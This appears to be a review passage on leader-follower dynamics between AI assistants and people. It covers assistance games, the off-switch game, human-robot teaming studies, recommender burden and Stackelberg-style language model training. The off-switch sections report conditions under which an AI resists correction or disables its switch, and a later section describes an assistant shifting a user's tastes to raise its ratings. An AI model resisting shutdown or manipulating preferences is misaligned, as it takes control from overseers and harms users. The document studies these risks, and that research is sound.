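In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A developer who tested a model only against copies of itself would not have found them.

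## An AI assistant and the person it serves

Unlike the agents in the last two sections, which bargained over how to divide something, an assistant is supposed to share the goal of the person it works for. If both knew that goal perfectly, it would hardly matter which one led, as with the robot joints that shared a reward. Having a leader could still help. Suppose they have to use the same file format, and format A is worth 2 to each while format B is worth 1. Whoever leads would pick A, but without a leader they could stay stuck on B, because neither gains by switching alone.

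When both parties have the same payoff, every leader-follower solution is also an equilibrium of simultaneous play, but the reverse does not hold, although *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok et al., 2023) states that the two are equivalent. If the leader chooses *x*, the follower chooses *y*, and both receive 3*xy* − *x*² − *y*², neither gains by moving alone from *x* = *y* = 0, so that point is an equilibrium of simultaneous play. A leader would instead choose a nonzero *x*, because the follower's best response is *y* = 1.5*x*, which gives both 1.25*x*² rather than zero.

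The order matters much more when only one of them knows the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a model of this situation, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but the reward depends on something only the person knows. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to what that might be. Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to specify teaching or learning as an objective.

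### Letting the person set the course

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a version in which the person acts first in each step. The robot sees her action, updates its beliefs about her goal and then acts. Because she knows it will do this, her best action depends on what it currently believes.

Suppose she is making either soup or salad. Both need a knife, but only soup needs a pot. If she wants soup, taking out the pot first lets the robot infer this and start boiling water, whereas taking out the knife first wouldn't show which dish she is making. She is solving the leader's problem from the first section by choosing her action for the response it will produce, and here that response helps them both.

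*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant that play assistance games repeatedly while both are still learning. Its algorithms have the human change strategy rarely and the assistant adjust quickly. The cursor experiments had the same difference in speed, which let people lead the machine.

Early assistance games had at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with around 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, too many for an assistant to consider one by one.

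Experiments with people also give some support for having the assistant follow. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot inferred people's goals from their movements and changed its plan to fit. Teams performed better with this robot, and participants thought so too. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), participants felt safer with a version of the robot they fully controlled. One explained that it "wasn't moving on its own".

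### Why an assistant would accept being switched off

A person who directs an AI assistant also needs to be able to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an AI that is trying to serve her would have a reason to let her switch it off. The AI is considering an action but isn't sure she would want it. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off. In the model, switching off has a value of 0, whether the AI or the person does it.

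Suppose the action is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and the AI puts the chance that she wants it at 70%. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the AI waits and she always chooses correctly, the good cases go ahead and the bad ones don't, so waiting is worth 7. In general:

> advantage of waiting over the next best option = the smaller of the expected gain from good cases and the expected loss from bad cases

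In the example, the expected gain is 7 and the expected loss is 6, so the advantage of waiting is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The AI doesn't need to be told to obey the person, because it learns something about its own objective from her decision.

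The advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The table uses the same payoffs and adds a case where she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| AI's confidence that she wants the action | Act immediately | Wait, she never errs | Wait, she errs 10% of the time | Best choice if she errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | 1 | −0.9 | Switch itself off |
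| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 | Wait |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | Wait |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | Act immediately |

With this person, waiting is best only if the AI's confidence is between about 18% and 95%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a slightly different model, in which the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the AI's uncertainty and the person's reliability. Their example of an AI that should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because its task is clear and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it.

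### When the argument for deferring fails

The car is right to ignore the toddler only if its confidence is justified. Suppose an AI is 99% confident that people want actions like the one above, but they want them only 80% of the time. It acts immediately because it calculates that this is the best choice, and it earns 4 on average. Waiting for the person, who errs 10% of the time, would have earned 6.8.

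*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists further conditions under which an AI might resist correction. An AI with a wrong prior about the person's values or rationality can do so even in an assistance game, a result the paper credits to Carey. An AI that has another way to find out what she wants might also prefer to disable the switch, learn the answer and decide for itself.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the result assumes the AI is already trying to serve the person. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and an AI with some other goal gains nothing from learning that she disapproves. The off-switch game is therefore better read as an argument about how to design a well-meaning assistant than as protection against a badly designed one.

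Designers could instead make deference a separate objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this in a version of the game where the AI and the person each see things that the other doesn't. It penalises the AI for disabling the off switch, so keeping the switch working no longer depends on the AI's uncertainty.

### When the assistant goes first

The AI in the off-switch game moves first, even when it defers to the person. It proposes an action, and she decides whether to allow it. This order suits an assistant that knows more than she does about how to reach her goal. For example, a travel assistant that has searched every connection can suggest a route she has never heard of and so couldn't easily ask for.

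But the right to refuse protects her only from proposals that are worse than nothing. If the assistant proposes an option worth 1 to her when another is worth 10, and she can only accept or refuse, she accepts. She would notice the loss only if she knew about the better option, and she may be using the assistant because she doesn't.

An assistant that goes first can also be easier to work with, if people can tell what it will do. The robots in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) choose sequences of actions whose first steps reveal the rest. A robot collecting objects, for example, might take a slightly longer route because its first move makes the remaining ones obvious. The longer route is worthwhile if it saves the person more time than it adds for the robot. People in the study steered a small remote-controlled robot alongside an autonomous one, whose actions they had to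 predict and adapt to.

Telling people the plan may work better than starting to carry it out. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), people and a robot rotated a table together on a screen. If they chose opposite directions, the table didn't move. In one condition, people learned only that they had disagreed, while in another the robot told them which way to turn. People were generally more likely to follow the spoken command than to switch to the robot's direction after learning only that they had disagreed. Following the robot helped the team because its plan led to the better of the two ways to finish. But a mistaken robot could also mislead people more easily if they tend to follow its commands.

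### People working with robots that lead or follow

Two experiments with physical robots seem to conflict on whether people want to lead. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), 24 people each worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and build eight Lego kits. Every participant tried three ways of dividing the work, in varying order. The robot always decided the sequence of the tasks.

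| Who assigned the tasks | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot assigned all of them | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Person chose their own, robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Person assigned all of them | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

People were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, although the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing the decision. One participant found comparing times for three workers "a headache". Another objected that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". A few suggested that the robot assign the tasks but let people override it.

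About four fifths of the time saved came from faster scheduling rather than faster assembly. Participants scheduled with pen and paper, only once in each condition, so practice or better software might have narrowed the gap. When people had a say, they gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them.

In the other experiment, reported in *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024), 48 people each worked with a robot that could change roles. Each person had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern of 20 coloured blocks and then had to reproduce it on a shared table, with a partial reminder. The person and the robot could each choose tasks for themselves or assign them to the other. The robot waited for the person to start, estimated how much they wanted to lead and how well they were doing, and adjusted its plan. If the person made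 too many mistakes, the robot took over more of the planning. Participants could refuse a task from the robot, but the researchers deliberately made refusing a two-step process.

In interviews afterwards, the researchers sorted people by the role they had preferred:

| Preference | People |
|---|---|
| Lead | 17 |
| Collaborate, leaning towards leading | 20 |
| Collaborate, leaning towards following | 4 |
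| Follow | 3 |
| None of these | 4 |

Of the 48 people, 37 leaned towards leading. On the hardest pattern, people chose fewer tasks for themselves and the robot assigned more. This shift was partly their choice, but the robot also took over when they made mistakes, so it doesn't show how much control they wanted to give up.

People made fewer mistakes with the robot and found the task less demanding than when they worked alone. Working alone, 28 of the 48 made at least one mistake, compared with 3 to 12 on the patterns they did with the robot. But everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The study also didn't compare this robot with one that always led or always followed, so it can't show that changing roles caused the improvement. An earlier online study, which Noormohammadi-Asl describes in *Preference and Performance-Based Adaptive Task Planning in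 Human-Robot Collaboration*, did compare fixed strategies. In that study, a robot that balanced its own objectives with the person's kept up both the team's performance and people's opinion of the robot.

The two main experiments tested different things. Gombolay and colleagues had people try each arrangement, and the planning people handed over was a tedious calculation that the robot did well. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues asked people whether they would rather assign tasks or receive them, after they had worked with a robot that was slower than they were and that they had been told might make mistakes. People may want to lead in general and still be glad to give up a chore. In a household study that Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite, people said they preferred less autonomous robots but leaned towards the autonomous one for carrying biscuits to the living room.

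Neither experiment tests the main argument for following, because the person had no private goal. The Lego team aimed to finish quickly, and the block robot already knew the correct pattern. It makes sense for a robot to lead when it knows the right answer and plans faster than a person. The results might be very different if only the person knew what to build.

### An assistant that learns how people react

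A leader can learn which actions produce useful reactions without learning what the follower wants. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm does this by trial and error, much like the machine that steered people watching a cost bar. The planners that influence drivers also choose moves for their effect on those drivers.

The reactions an assistant learns to produce may include changes in the person's opinions and tastes. Suppose someone rates the news summaries her assistant writes. Today she would give balanced summaries a 7 and one-sided ones a 5, but after a month of reading one-sided summaries, she would give those a 9. An assistant that goes by her current ratings will write balanced summaries, while one that tries each style for a month and compares the final ratings will write one-sided ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, and we can't tell from the ratings whether she would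 have agreed to the change beforehand.

The standard assistance game assumes that the person's goal is fixed, so the robot can learn it but not change it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists two of the principles behind such games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. If the robot can also change those preferences, its designer has to decide whether to judge the result by the person's preferences before the change or after it.

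Being able to refuse protects her little against this, since she might accept every summary along the way. An assistant that only follows can also shift her tastes, for example by giving her more of whatever she chose yesterday, but it has no incentive to look for the shifts that raise its score. The robot experiments couldn't have detected either effect, because the experimenters set the goal.

### What it costs people to steer an algorithm

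Letting the user commit first isn't enough if the algorithm responds for its own purposes. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users as leaders who commit to how they will engage with content, and the algorithm as a follower that best responds by recommending whatever keeps them engaged longest. The difficulty is that a user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with something, but an impulsive side decides how long they stay.

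One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8, but she listens to the singer for 40 minutes and to calm music for only 20. If she accepts whatever comes on, the algorithm plays the singer because she listens for longer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, she has to turn down the singer more than half the time.

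Turning the singer down gives up 8 now in return for 10 instead of 8 from then on. A single refusal is enough to identify her in this model if the singer's other listeners never refuse. If *γ* is her patience, in the same sense as in the bargaining model, refusing pays if:

> 10*γ*/(1 − *γ*) > 8/(1 − *γ*), so *γ* > 0.8

Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which here has to be longer than five rounds. In general:

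> horizon needed = value of the better content / (value of the better content − value of the tempting content)

The closer the two values are, the further ahead she has to plan. If the singer were worth 9, she would need a horizon of more than ten rounds. These thresholds apply when users who want the tempting content dominate, so the algorithm recommends it by default. Users who look far enough ahead accept a one-time loss to retrain the algorithm. Short-sighted users keep listening to the singer, and Shirali describes them as aligned to the algorithm, although they are formally the leaders.

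A platform can reduce this burden by giving people a slightly inconvenient way to object. Suppose the app has a "not interested" button, and pressing it lowers her payoff by 1. She can press it and still listen to the singer about half the time, so she gives up less to identify herself. The horizon she needs drops from 5 rounds to 3.5. The button works because people who like the singer have no reason to accept that loss.

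In related models that Shirali reviews, the platform commits first and users respond. Users still have an incentive to act strategically, and they tend to exaggerate how much they differ from other users. Someone might skip a song she likes so that the platform doesn't mistake her for a typical fan. Whichever side commits first, people have to give up things they enjoy to get better recommendations later.

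Shirali's results are theoretical, and they assume that users know how much they value each kind of content and that the algorithm knows their strategies. People who can't tell in advance which music will help them work would probably find it harder to choose a strategy. In the model, the user has to plan around the algorithm's response because the algorithm, as the follower, has the wrong goal. If it tried to maximise what she values, she could just tell it what she wanted.

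### A leader and a follower inside one model

Some recent work on training language models uses "leader" and "follower" in a different sense, in which the user is neither. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains a model to play both roles. The leader writes an answer and the follower tries to improve it.

The method is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then tune the language model to score highly. A single score per answer can't represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose there are three answers and three equally large groups of people:

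| Group | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever answer the leader gives, the follower can reply with one that most people prefer. If one group is larger than the others, the leader does best to choose that group's favourite, because that answer loses to its strongest rival by the smallest margin. Randomising wouldn't help the leader, since the follower sees the answer and not only the odds.

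Training repeats these steps:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer as the leader.
2. The same model receives the prompt, that answer and a request to improve it, and writes a second answer as the follower.
3. A preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, compares them.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the follower to win these comparisons more often and the leader to lose them less often. A penalty keeps both close to the original model.

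The follower learns faster than the leader, five times as fast in the best setting. The leader therefore trains against a follower that has mostly adapted to it, as in the earlier section on adaptation rates.

The benefit comes when a user asks for another attempt. In the three-answer example, if the model picks at random each time, a user whose favourite is A has a 56% chance of seeing it within two tries and a 70% chance within three. If the leader writes the first answer and the follower writes the rest, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because the follower gives the next answer around the circle each time.

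Pásztor and colleagues first tested the method on a very small model, with half a billion parameters. The preference model favoured the follower's answers over the leader's 60.5% of the time. The follower also beat a model trained to find a Nash equilibrium 59% of the time, while the leader tied with it. When the follower revised that model's answers, its revisions won 60% of comparisons, so it had learned to improve answers it had not written.

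The results for a larger model with 8 billion parameters were mixed. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, the follower's win rate was 45% and the leader's was 35%. But on a test of whether answers obey checkable instructions, accuracy fell from 72% for the leader to 62% for the follower. A revision can therefore score higher with the judge while following the user's instructions less closely.

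The leader and follower here are also opponents, since one wins a comparison only when the other loses, whereas an assistant and its user are supposed to want the same thing. The follower's request to improve the answer also doesn't include what this particular user disliked, so a user who wanted A and got it on the first try would be offered C next unless she stopped there.
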